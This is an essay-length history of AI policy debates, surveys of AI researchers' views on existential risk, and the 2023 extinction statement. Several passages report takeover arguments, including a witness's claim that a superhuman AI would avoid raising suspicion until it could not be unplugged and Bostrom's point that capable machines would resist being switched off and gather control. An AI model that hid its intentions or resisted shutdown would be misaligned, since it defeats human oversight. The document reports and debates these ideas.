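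The proposal for electronic persons attracted the most attention. In her draft, Delvaux asked the Commission to consider a legal status for the most sophisticated robots, "with specific rights and obligations", including a duty to pay for any damage they caused. She also described a fund that could receive payments made to robots for their services. The Parliament removed the mention of rights and the payments to robots, and added that any such status would be for "the long run". The status remained one of six options for the Commission to study, alongside compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The resolution also states that responsibility must lie with a human for the time being.

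Whether to create a new kind of legal person is mainly a question for lawyers. Companies are legal persons, though nobody thinks they are conscious. Nevejans replied that humans always act on a company's behalf. She argued that if a human also acts through the robot, electronic personality adds complexity and achieves nothing, and if no human does, a machine without a will of its own cannot take part in legal life. She thought insurance and a fund would compensate victims better.

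The proposal rests on the technical premise that robots that learn from their own experience behave unpredictably. The Parliament argued that when such a robot makes autonomous decisions, the traditional rules therefore cannot identify who should pay. The premise was correct, as Nick Jennings had told British MPs, but people still choose the training data, test the robot, sell it and decide where to use it. A court may find it difficult to divide the blame among them, but that does not mean none of them is responsible.

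The Parliament also corrected the draft on a related point. Delvaux had suggested that the more a robot could learn or act on its own, the less responsible other parties should be, which would have given manufacturers a reason to sell machines they could not control. In the adopted version, greater autonomy and longer training increase the trainer's responsibility. MEPs also improved some descriptions of the technology. They changed robots' "independent decisions" to "quasi-independent" ones, as the Green member Max Andersson had proposed. Another member, Angel Dzhambazki, had suggested a new recital about machines with the capacity "to think", which the Parliament adopted after changing the phrase to "to be trained".

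These changes make it hard to blame every fault on a lack of AI researchers. Politicians made several good corrections. Before the Parliament voted to keep Asimov's laws, a lawyer explained what was wrong with the recital on them, so the drafters had the advice and did not follow it. The demand for understandable computations is the clearest example of an error that required technical knowledge to detect.

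Only one amendment openly appealed to researchers. In it, Comodini Cachia, Boni and Tadeusz Zwiefka wanted the Parliament to record that robotics researchers and innovators thought it might be too early for a liability framework. The Parliament left this out, but that does not show that it ignored good technical advice, because those researchers and innovators had an interest in avoiding liability.

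### What the resolution did well

Winfield praised the resolution's voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers. Under the code, engineers should protect people's safety and privacy, disclose dangers promptly, and design robots so that users can undo unwanted actions where possible. The attached "licence for designers" also includes a recommendation for kill switches. These precautions are sensible for a hospital robot but would be less reliable for the very capable machines in Bostrom's argument, which would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching them off.

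The licence also requires that robots be "identifiable as robots when interacting with humans". Delvaux's draft of May 2016 already included this requirement, more than a year before Oren Etzioni proposed a similar rule for AI systems in *The New York Times*. The annex to the resolution calls for access to a robot's source code and input data when investigators need to find the cause of an accident. That would help officials check a company's explanation.

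Delvaux and her colleagues knew they needed technical help. The European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI, with a proper budget and a staff of "regulators and external technical and ethical experts". The agency would monitor uses of robots, identify good standards, recommend rules and report to the Parliament every year. Bertolini, a legal scholar, had proposed a robotics agency at the April 2016 hearing, though with the narrower task of developing standards. The Parliament's idea probably owes something to him.

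### The open letter of 2018

In April 2018 more than 150 people signed an open letter to the Commission against giving robots a legal status. The signatories accepted that Europe needed rules for AI and robotics, but rejected the claim that victims could not establish who was liable without such a status. They wrote that this claim rested on an overestimate of what even the most advanced robots could do and on a "superficial understanding" of unpredictability and self-learning. They also blamed science fiction and sensational press reports for distorting people's view of robots.

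Nevejans organised the letter, and much of its legal argument comes from her 2016 study, including the point that a legal person has human beings behind it. The charge about science fiction is awkward coming from her, since that study had warned of natural selection between humans and conscious robots. The criticism of electronic persons was still sound, because the resolution concluded too quickly from the fact that learning systems can surprise people that nobody may be responsible for them.

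Headlines tended to describe the signatories as AI experts. The text of Digital Watch's *AI experts concerned about the idea of granting legal status to robots* is more exact, mentioning experts in AI and robotics, industry leaders, and specialists in law, medicine and ethics. The total of over 150 therefore includes people who were not AI researchers, and this description does not show how many were. Noel Sharkey, who had corrected the British definition of autonomous weapons, was one of the signatories. Some of the industry leaders may have had a commercial interest in the matter, although the letter did not ask for less liability. Giving robots legal responsibility might even have helped manufacturers by letting them blame their products.

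The letter is another case of AI researchers joining a public debate when a specific proposal affected their work, as they had over autonomous weapons in 2015. It came 14 months after the Parliament's vote and almost two years after Delvaux first published the proposal. It was about liability, so it does not show what the signatories thought about existential risk.

### What the Commission did

The Commission welcomed the debate but did not adopt the more unusual proposals. In the European Commission's *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017), an official who had addressed a seminar at the Parliament wrote that the committee's initiative "comes at the right time". The Commission later asked experts whether existing liability rules were adequate for AI. They concluded that legal personality for robots was unnecessary, according to Agence Europe's *Experts suggest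 that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'*. A Commission official who presented their report to the Legal Affairs Committee in January 2020 stressed that it was not the Commission's own position, according to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The experts also recommended treating high-risk and low-risk uses of AI differently, which is more useful than distinguishing systems by whether they have a body.

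The Commission did not create the agency either, though the EU's AI Act later provided for a scientific panel of independent experts. In 2018 the Commission instead chose a temporary advisory group. It invited applications in March and appointed 52 members, whom its *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes as representatives of academia, civil society and industry. The group was to help carry out the EU's AI strategy, recommend policy, and draft ethics guidelines. It also steered the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone interested in AI, according to the National Law Review.

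The open call improved on Delvaux's use of unnamed experts because outsiders could see who was advising the Commission. The group's members included Rossi and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER. Galanos counts the group among the bodies that heard from more specialists. But the group's three categories describe where members worked rather than their expertise. An industry representative could be a machine-learning researcher or a lobbyist, and a professor could be a computer scientist or a lawyer.

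Unlike the researchers at the Parliament's workshop, the members of this group wrote the text themselves. Their ethics guidelines, published in April 2019, dealt mainly with matters such as privacy, fairness and human oversight. A short passage near the end covered longer-term concerns and recommended regular assessment because the possible effects were large and the uncertainty was great. A footnote added that many people considered superintelligence unrealistic.

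## What AI researchers said when asked

Parliaments and governments questioned only a few AI researchers between 2014 and 2018, and most of those thought the danger to humanity remote. Surveys reached many more, and began long before Hawking's and Musk's warnings. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Among other things, he asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered this question called the risk negligible, most of the others substantial, and a few overwhelming. Müller and Bostrom (2016) mentioned this poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* when reporting their own survey, which the White House report later cited.

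### An average of 18 per cent

Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would one day exist and to assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 18 per cent.

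The 18 per cent is the average probability that respondents gave, not the share of them who expected a catastrophe. If one person answers 90 per cent and four answer zero, the average is also 18 per cent. Answers differed widely between the four groups that Müller and Bostrom approached, which the average does not show.

| Group | Replies | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
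| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

More than 40 per cent of the replies came from the AGI conferences. Most people there did technical work, so many count as AI researchers, but people who travel to a conference on AGI probably take it more seriously than most of their colleagues do. They also knew who was asking, since Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the events. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors are a better guide to the field as a whole. Their estimates averaged about 7 per cent, less than half the headline figure. That is still a high chance of human extinction, though it is based on only 55 replies.

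The White House drafters quoted the overall median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which was 2040, but the median among the most cited authors was 2050.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni thought that Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honoured for long and significant contributions to AI. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 80 who replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose "never". Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligent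 AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked people for a date, not whether they saw a threat. He had treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that people who chose a later date were not worried. Russell was one of the fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years", and was plainly worried. Most experts also expect the worst of climate change to be decades away, and few people take that as a reason to ignore it.

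Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed, because someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050 would naturally expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years. By their count, 75 per cent of Etzioni's respondents thought superintelligence would come eventually, so his headline could equally have called it inevitable.

They were right that a date is not a measure of danger, but they overstated their own evidence a little. They wrote that more than half of the most cited researchers saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The figure was more than half of 29 people, and it combined outcomes that were merely bad on balance with existential catastrophe. Etzioni's poll contained some evidence for his side, since the quarter of fellows who answered "never" had little reason to fear a superintelligence they thought impossible.

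In a published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he maintained that scientists should use data to judge claims about the risk. Much better data existed by then but was still unpublished.

### The larger surveys of 2016 and 2023

Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, as the House of Commons committee was opening its hearings, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and four colleagues surveyed 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Their paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), used a stricter definition of HLMI than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

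The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an outcome that the questionnaire described as "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)" and 20 per cent to an extremely good one. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 45 years and a 10 per cent chance within nine. Witnesses who told politicians that general AI was very far off were close to the 45-year estimate, but they left out the 10 per cent chance that it would arrive within nine years.

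Grace and colleagues also showed respondents Russell's explanation of why a very capable machine with slightly wrong goals would be dangerous. Seventy per cent thought the problem was at least moderately important, but 63 per cent thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Most researchers in 2016 accepted that the problem was real but thought it could wait, which probably describes their mood better than any probability estimate does.

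Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey in October 2023, a few months after the launch of GPT-4, with researchers who had published in six leading venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 replies. To test how much the wording mattered, they asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction.

| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
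|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. On a separate question about the long-run effects of HLMI, 38 per cent put at least a 10 per cent chance on an extremely bad outcome. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68 per cent, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something as bad as extinction. About 35 per cent said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 38 per cent said faster progress would. More than half thought people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

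Most of the rise in researchers' support for AI safety research came before the public had heard of ChatGPT. Just under half of the respondents in 2016 wanted society to give it higher priority. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers in 2019 and reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that 68 per cent were in favour. The figure for 2023 was 70 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had changed the definition of safety research, which may explain part of the rise.

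In 2016, the typical machine-learning researcher expected AI to do more good than harm and to reach human level in the second half of the century, and thought there was perhaps one chance in twenty of a disaster on the scale of extinction. A politician who had consulted the whole field would therefore have heard a view that neither the celebrities nor most of the expert witnesses were expressing.

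### What worries researchers most

Jack Stilgoe and colleagues at University College London thought such questions gave a distorted picture. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the public debate, and that this favours extreme promises and threats. In June and July 2024 they surveyed people who had recently posted papers on AI to a large online archive, and analysed 4,260 responses. The sample includes some social scientists and some scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool, but 75 per cent of respondents said their job mostly involved AI.

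These researchers were more optimistic about AI than the public. Eighty-seven per cent thought the benefits equalled or outweighed the risks, compared with 57 per cent in a survey of the British public. But both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three most likely negative effects.

O'Donovan and colleagues then asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Members of the team read 3,718 answers and assigned each to one to three categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and job losses (7.1). Hype was at 5.1 per cent and existential risk at 3.4 per cent, or about 126 people. O'Donovan and colleagues present this "3%" as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives.

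The number depends on where the team drew the boundaries between categories. Someone who wrote about AI that does not share human values went under "alignment and control", and someone who wrote that AGI was coming before anyone was ready went under "safety". Adding every category that might contain a fear of losing control to machines gives:

- existential risk, 3.4 per cent
- alignment and control, 4.0 per cent
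- advanced AI, 2.0 per cent
- unspecified safety, 1.6 per cent
- disempowerment, 1.0 per cent

The total is 12.0 per cent, but this is an upper limit, because an answer such as "rogue AI might escape our control and kill everyone" could be counted in two or three of these categories. Such overlaps were common, since the percentages for all the categories add up to about 137. If the five overlapped as much as possible, only 4.0 per cent of the answers would be in any of them, so the true share is between 4 and 12 per cent. Some of those answers were not about catastrophe at all, while a few people who wrote about malicious use may have been thinking of an engineered plague.

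The 12 per cent result does not conflict with the 38 per cent who in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a one-in-ten chance, because the questions were different. A researcher might think that AI will almost certainly flood elections with false information and has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity. She may well name false information as her greatest worry, even though she would put the probability of extinction at 5 per cent if asked.

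How worried researchers appear to be about misinformation depends heavily on the form of the question. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various developments deserved, and 86 per cent of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked for a single worry less than a year later, 8.8 per cent named misinformation. Respondents who named one worry could still take others seriously, so the 3.4 per cent is not the share of researchers who take existential risk seriously.

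A better argument supports O'Donovan's side. By Huw Price's rule about improbable disasters, a 5 per cent chance of extinction should outweigh almost any other worry, so a researcher who really believed that estimate should have named extinction first. Few did, perhaps because they do not hold their probabilities very firmly, or perhaps only because people tend to worry about what is near and familiar.

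The claim about a few dominant voices is plausible, but the survey cannot establish it because it did not measure who speaks in the debate. The claim also differs from Galanos's complaint, which was about speakers from outside AI, whereas the "prominent scientists" in this account include AI researchers. On this view, the people missing from the debate are the thousands of less famous researchers, whose concerns are more varied. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers in general regard AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. That goes further than their data, since 51 per cent of their respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and only 24 per cent disagreed. The survey answers also date from mid-2024, and much of what AI can do now was not possible then.

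### Familiarity with the arguments

Belief in AGI partly explains which problems researchers worry about. In O'Donovan's survey, 5 per cent of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. The sceptics were five times as likely as the believers to name hype.

Severin Field tested another explanation, that researchers dismiss the danger because they do not know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field asked 111 people, mostly academics, how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself and gather resources. Only 21 per cent knew that term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

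Another term was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field describes two clusters of belief, one in which AI is a tool that people control and another in which it is an agent that they may not be able to control.

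Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so knowledge accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. About one respondent in eleven was a professional safety researcher, and most of these came from a fellowship programme devoted to the subject. They would be both well informed and worried whether the knowledge or the worry came first. Field also randomly assigned participants to read either a short passage by Russell on alignment or one from a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Opinions hardly changed in either group. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, a clear explanation from Russell would probably have had some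 effect.

Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Although these views seem opposed, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. That is a reasonable position, but debates between alarmed and dismissive experts tend to leave it out.

In a survey of 475 AAAI members described by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Field similarly found that only 27 per cent of respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce it. These results do not show that researchers think AGI is far away, because those who doubt current methods may expect better ones soon. When the AAAI members had to choose, 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of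 risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

### Response rates

Most researchers who receive these surveys ignore them, and the larger surveys have had the lower response rates.

| Survey | Year of survey | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 170 | 31% |
| Etzioni's poll | 2016 | 80 | 41% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 | 17% |
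| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% |

The last figure includes everyone who started the questionnaire. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4 per cent of those invited.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, which may well be the case on this subject. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom because he thought that even writing such a questionnaire is "biased and is a waste of time". They then pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether those who don't reply think differently. In the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the people who did not reply tended to have stronger publication records, and in 2019 they were more likely to work in industry.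 The surveys therefore probably underrepresent the views of senior people in companies. In 2016, though, neither seniority nor citations made much difference to when respondents expected HLMI.

In the 2023 survey, just over 1,000 researchers, or 38 per cent of the 2,704 who answered the question about long-run effects, put at least a 10 per cent chance on an outcome as bad as extinction. All of them had published at a leading venue the year before. At least that many researchers held this view, however the 85 per cent who didn't respond to the survey would have answered. In 2015, Scott Alexander looked for AI researchers who were worried about the risk and listed about a dozen.

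### The dispute over probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction at all. They think asking treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from Grace and colleagues themselves. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction through AI advances of any kind. The first is one way the second could happen, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the same thing happened in 2022, so random variation is not a very satisfying explanation.

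Dates were just as sensitive to wording. Half the respondents estimated how long it would take for HLMI to have a 50 per cent chance of existing, and their answers came to 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events.

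Even careful pollsters can misreport what a percentage measures. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts on AI, once reported that its panel gave "rapid" progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance on average. The institute had actually asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would choose "rapid" to describe progress in 2030, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). It corrected its report after critics pointed out the difference.

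Still, a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster needs some idea of how likely it is, and asking researchers what worries them most, without asking for numbers, does not provide one. Grace and colleagues defend their figures as educated guesses to consider alongside other evidence. They also published the full spread of answers, which partly answers the complaint that the figures hide disagreement. The figures are good evidence that many AI researchers do not rule out extinction, but poor evidence that its probability is 5 per cent rather than 1 or 20.

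It may be better to ask about events that people will be able to recognise when they happen. In May and June 2026 the same panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median of 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Such an event would be far less severe than extinction, but the median forecast in both groups was that it is more likely than not.

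### The 2016 forecasts ten years on

Forecasts of particular achievements are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Between 24 and 52 people answered each question. Each person gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and reported when the average passed 50 per cent. They added harder tasks in 2023.

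| Task | Asked in | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Researchers were still forecasting it in 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2016 | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | By 2026 AI was proving far harder, unsolved conjectures |
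| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, without help | 2016 | 2059 | AI proved several major conjectures in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | AI and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 |

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, which Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The next month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, and people still choose many of the problems, so AI may not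 have fully met the 2016 milestone for unaided research. Even so, a result like this came three years after the 2023 survey, in which researchers had expected it to take 27.

Experts were still divided shortly before it happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 per cent.

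Researchers also misjudged their own profession. In 2016 they expected machines to be able to replace surgeons several decades before AI researchers, whose work they thought would take 80 years or more to automate. In 2023 respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics as those that would take longest to automate. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents were completing, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours. Completing such tasks is far from replacing a researcher, but it is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 80 years or more.

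These are some of the most striking cases, and a fair score would cover all 32 milestones. Reaching a milestone before its 50 per cent date also does not by itself prove the forecast wrong, since the forecasters allowed some chance of an early arrival. But the errors in mathematics were large and all in the same direction, while the forecast for laundry was too optimistic, so moving every date earlier would not have corrected the forecasts.

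The expected date of HLMI also moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. A government that planned around the 2022 estimate would have relied on a date that the field gave up about a year later. Short-term forecasts seem to be more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median of a set of one-year predictions was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Those forecasters were unusually worried about AI and expected HLMI unusually soon, so their success does not show how other researchers would have done.

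This suggests that policymakers should trust researchers more about what AI can do now and in the next year or two than about what it will do in several decades. Officials and witnesses who put off the question of superintelligence because it was decades away were relying on researchers' least reliable forecasts. They should have planned for the whole range of dates, including the one-in-ten chance of an early arrival. The record doesn't help us judge researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, since someone who was wrong by decades about the Riemann hypothesis may still have been too optimistic, too pessimistic or about right about extinction.

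## The 2023 extinction statement and who speaks now

In 2016, AI researchers told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that general AI was too far off to worry about. The committee launched another inquiry into AI in October 2022 and held its first public session in January 2023. The first two witnesses were AI researchers who thought extinction was a real danger.

The chairman, Greg Clark, had asked ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier, to suggest questions for the inquiry, and it gave him three, about ethics, the economy, and the balance between innovation and harm. The witnesses, both from Oxford, were Maike Osborne (listed in the transcript as Michael), a professor of machine learning, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student in engineering science. Graham Stringer, the MP who had apologised in 2016 for asking "the 'Terminator' question", now asked directly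 whether people should be frightened of AI.

Osborne was cautious about current systems. In the transcript of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), she called predicting the future "a mug's game" and AI "very far from human-level intelligence". ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with a pair of scissors and a sticking plaster, though almost any child would use the plaster. Exeter College, Oxford's *Fellow in Engineering Science Professor Maike Osborne speaks* mentions her fondness for animal analogies, one of which she used to explain her main worry. In Paris in 1908, a dog rescued a child from the Seine and was given a piece of steak. It then began pushing children into the river to rescue them. AI likewise pursues the goals people state, which may not be the ones they meant.

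Cohen told the MPs that superhuman AI carried a different sort of risk because "it could kill everyone". He thought a system cleverer than humans in every domain would presumably avoid raising suspicion while people could still unplug it. The Week's *Call for regulation to stop AI ‘eliminating the whole human race’* reports that Osborne called the bleak scenario "realistic" because companies and countries were racing each other and seemed willing to abandon caution. Osborne compared the danger to nuclear weapons and hoped for international treaties.

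Nine people testified in the first two sessions of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry. Osborne and Cohen were clearly AI researchers, and the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Nigel Shadbolt, who testified in February, could arguably be counted too. The other five came from Google, Microsoft, BT, the trade body techUK and a company called Jiva.ai. AI researchers made up 22 per cent of the witnesses, or 44 per cent if Hall and Shadbolt are included. The Lords inquiry of 2017 had 12 per cent on the stricter count and 21 per cent on the broader one, but two sessions are too few to establish a trend.

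### One sentence

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in early May 2023 and told *The New York Times* that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted governments and others to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

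Two AI researchers, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, headed the list. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did executives from Microsoft and Google, though "notably not Meta", as *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* put it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions philosophers, ethicists, legal scholars, economists, political scientists and physicists. The physicists were somewhere in the middle of the long list, whereas in 2014 a physicist had been the most prominent signatory and an AI researcher who also signed had gone almost unnoticed.

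The May statement was deliberately brief and contained no request for restrictions, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it. In March the Future of Life Institute had called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Bengio and Stuart Russell signed that letter, but Elon Musk was almost the only head of an AI company who did, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records. In a preamble to the May statement, quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) by the German broadcaster DW, the organisers said that experts could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to open up discussion. The center's own headline was about "Top AI Scientists", while DW's was about executives.

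Political leaders took up the statement quickly. Less than two weeks after its release, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the alarm was loudest from the developers who had designed the technology, and "we must take those warnings seriously". In September Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement to the European Parliament, which in 2017 had removed a reference to the survival of the species from its robotics resolution. The British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement in October.

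In July 2023 Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Bengio said that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades. He asked for regulation and much more safety research. Russell wanted a compulsory "kill switch" for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and wanted companies to withdraw systems that broke the rules.

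All three witnesses count as AI researchers, although Amodei also ran a company. All four witnesses at the Senate's first hearing on AI, in 2016, also count as AI researchers, but they saw no imminent threat and asked mainly for research money. Senators therefore heard from AI researchers in both years, but what the researchers told them had changed by 2023.

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

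Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had thought machines were 30 to 50 years or more away from becoming cleverer than people, and that he no longer thought so. His reasons were partly technical. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. Thousands of identical copies can each train on different data and then pool the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains what all of them have learned. People pass on knowledge by talking and writing, which is far slower. Hinton also observed that the largest language models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet stored many more facts than any one person knows. He inferred that their method of learning might be better than the brain's.

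These points concern how capable AI may become, which Hinton was as well placed to judge as anyone. They do not show that a very capable system would harm people. To support that claim, he relied on an argument close to Bostrom's, that gaining control helps a system achieve almost any goal.

Bengio's change was more surprising, because in 2015 he had complained of "fear-mongering". He said that ChatGPT and its successors had made him revise his estimate of the time left. In 2023 he wrote that researchers find the conclusion hard to accept because it makes them question the value of their own work. If he was right, some of the earlier scepticism had nothing to do with the evidence, but the same could be true of worry among researchers whose reputations now depend on it.

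Hinton and Bengio had decided that the danger from AI was urgent, but neither had discovered a new argument for the danger. Bostrom had published his argument in 2014, and most machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 accepted that the problem was real but thought it could wait.

### The researchers who disagreed

Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June 2023 that the fear of AI taking over was "preposterously ridiculous". He thought the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, so engineers need not build it into a machine. He also thought it was too early to design safety measures. He said nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one yet.

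Bostrom's argument does not require a wish to dominate, so LeCun's first point partly misses it. LeCun's comparison with the turbojet is better. Amodei (2026) made a similar point that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones, and that studying them for this purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bengio and Russell, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, evidently disagreed.

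In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were spreading the fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for the same purpose. Hinton replied that he did not fit Ng's theory, because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. This is a good answer for Hinton, and for Bengio and Russell, who were university professors, but it does not answer the charge against the company heads. LeCun also had an interest in the outcome, since Meta was giving its models away and had much to lose from restrictions on open-source AI.

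Fisher and Severini argue that policymakers overlooked these divisions and took the statement for the uniform opinion of experts. Their main example is Guterres. They distinguish two disagreements. People who expect AGI to transform society disagree about whether it will be a blessing or a threat, and this debate gets most of the attention. The other disagreement is about whether AGI will transform society at all. Fisher and Severini think this question has to come first, because the size of any benefit or threat depends on the answer.

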